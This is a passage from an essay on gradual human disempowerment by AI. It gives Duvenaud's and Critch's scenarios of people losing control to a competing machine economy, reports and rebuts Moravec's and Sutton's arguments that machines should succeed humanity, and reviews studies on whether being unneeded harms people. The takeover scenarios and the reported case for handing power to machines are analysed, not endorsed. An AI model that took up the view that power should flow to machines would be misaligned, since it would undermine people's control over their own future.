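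Duvenaud expects a long and pleasant period first, with people living in luxury apartments while the machine economy grows around them. He thinks the authorities might later come to see it as a criminal waste for a few humans to occupy an acre that could support millions of virtual minds. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that the Earth holds a negligible share of the solar system's resources, so machines could leave much of it to people while giving up almost nothing. Duvenaud replied that somebody has to be able to promise this and keep the promise. Monkeys in a forest beside a growing city are safe if one government decides to protect the forest, but not if each builder decides about his own plot.

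Rough arithmetic suggests how soon scarcity might come. People use about 20 terawatts of power, and about 90,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth's surface. Energy use could therefore double about 12 times before it matched that sunlight, though farming would come under pressure well before then. Those 12 doublings would take about 280 years at 3% growth a year, or 12 years if the machine economy doubled every year.

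The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, estimates a 50% chance that people will gradually hand over control in a way that leads to extinction. He thinks the handover would most likely happen in the 2030s, with the last people dying in the 2040s. His personal estimates depend on either extremely fast growth or some other cause of death, such as the pollution and wars he also mentions. Losing influence wouldn't cause any of these, but it would make people less able to prevent them.

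### Those who welcome machine successors

Some people think machines should take our place. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that once machines could carry on our culture without us, "our DNA will find itself out of a job". This didn't trouble him. *The Futurist* (1999) quotes his view that intelligent machines will learn our skills and share our values, so we can regard them as the children of our minds. He also wanted people to be supported in the meantime, so he proposed taxing automated companies and gradually lowering the pension age until it reached birth. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he told Blair that this would "retire the entire human race".

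Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for work on how machines learn from experience, gave a more formal argument in Shanghai in 2025. According to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), it has four premises: the world has no consensus on how to run itself, researchers will eventually create true intelligence, it will surpass human intelligence, and power naturally flows to the most intelligent agents. In the abstract of another talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton calls AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and says people should embrace it with courage and pride.

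The fourth premise is doubtful even among people, since physicists rarely run countries. But if all four premises are true, they show at most that machines will gain power. Something can be inevitable and still be bad, as death is, so Sutton needs a further reason to think that machines gaining power would make the world better.

Moravec has a reason to be glad to leave the world to machines, because he expects them to share our values. Parents can be glad to leave the world to their children partly because they brought them up. The main objection is that competition might shape the machines more than people do. Duvenaud argues that competition favours whatever grows fastest, and that machines selected this way needn't care about anything people value. They might not even be conscious. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a technologically brilliant civilisation with nobody to experience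 it as a "Disneyland with no children".

Sutton also thinks it would be wrong to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. If AI systems can suffer, that is a serious reason to treat them well, but people can give others rights without giving up their own. Duvenaud adds that machines left to compete with each other might create slaves too. If AI successors would be better, people who were still in charge could check that first and then decide to hand over control.

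### Whether being unneeded is bad in itself

Suppose people were no longer useful but kept a good income, their rights and the vote. The philosopher John Danaher argues in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that they should welcome the end of work. He thinks most paid work is bad for the people who do it, and getting worse. Employers have too much power over their staff, jobs are insecure, and work takes up so much of life that people plan even their education and free time around it. People who love their jobs could do the same things without a boss.

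Danaher worries more about machines taking over what people do outside work. If AI makes all the scientific discoveries and solves all the moral and political problems, people may become passive recipients of its benefits. He considers merging people with machines to help them keep up, but prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, in which people devote themselves to games and other pursuits they choose for their own sake. Chess players already live a little like this, since few of them seem to find the game pointless even though a phone plays it better.

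Anca Gheaus and Lisa Herzog argued in 2016 that work gives people four goods besides money: excellence, community, recognition and the chance to contribute to society. A chess club can offer the first three to people without jobs, but it is less able to offer the fourth, because the rest of society is no worse off if a player quits.

Studies of unemployment seem at first to support Gheaus and Herzog. In 2009, Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser combined the results of more than 300 studies and found psychological problems in 34% of unemployed people, compared with 16% of people with jobs. Distressed people are more likely to lose their jobs, but studies that followed the same people over time found that losing a job also increased their distress. In the Austrian village of Marienthal, where the textile mill closed around 1930, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that people borrowed about half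 as many library books as before, although they had far more time to read. Jahoda later concluded that a job gives people a daily structure, contact with others, status and a shared purpose.

Unemployed people also lose income and face the shame of not doing what others expect of them. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb isolated part of this in 2014, using a long-running German survey. When long-term unemployed people reached retirement, their life satisfaction rose, although they had not become more useful. For people who retired from a job, it hardly changed on average. Much of the misery of unemployment therefore seems to come from being expected to work, and that expectation might disappear if nobody worked.

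But shame doesn't seem to explain everything. Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues ran an experiment with Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, giving some of them paid work and others the same money without work. The work improved their mental well-being, but the money alone didn't. Two-thirds of the workers were willing to keep working for a while without pay. The refugees had little else to do in the camp, so the experiment may be better evidence that people need an occupation than that they need to be useful.

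People may need only a little paid work to benefit from it. Daiga Kamerāde and colleagues followed about 70,000 people in Britain and found in 2019 that a job of up to eight hours a week brought most of the mental health benefits of employment. So a society could share out a small amount of human work, if customers or voters wanted that work to exist.

People can also be needed without having a job, as parents, friends and neighbours are. A grandmother who looks after a toddler twice a week is useful in a way that Danaher's chess player isn't, and she might have more time for it if nobody in the family had to work. She would no longer be needed for this if the family came to prefer a robot nanny. None of this evidence comes from a society where work had ended for everyone, so it can't show whether people would adapt as well as German pensioners have. Those pensioners also know the state will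 pay them next month. Danaher's players would need the same assurance, and without jobs they would have less power to demand it.
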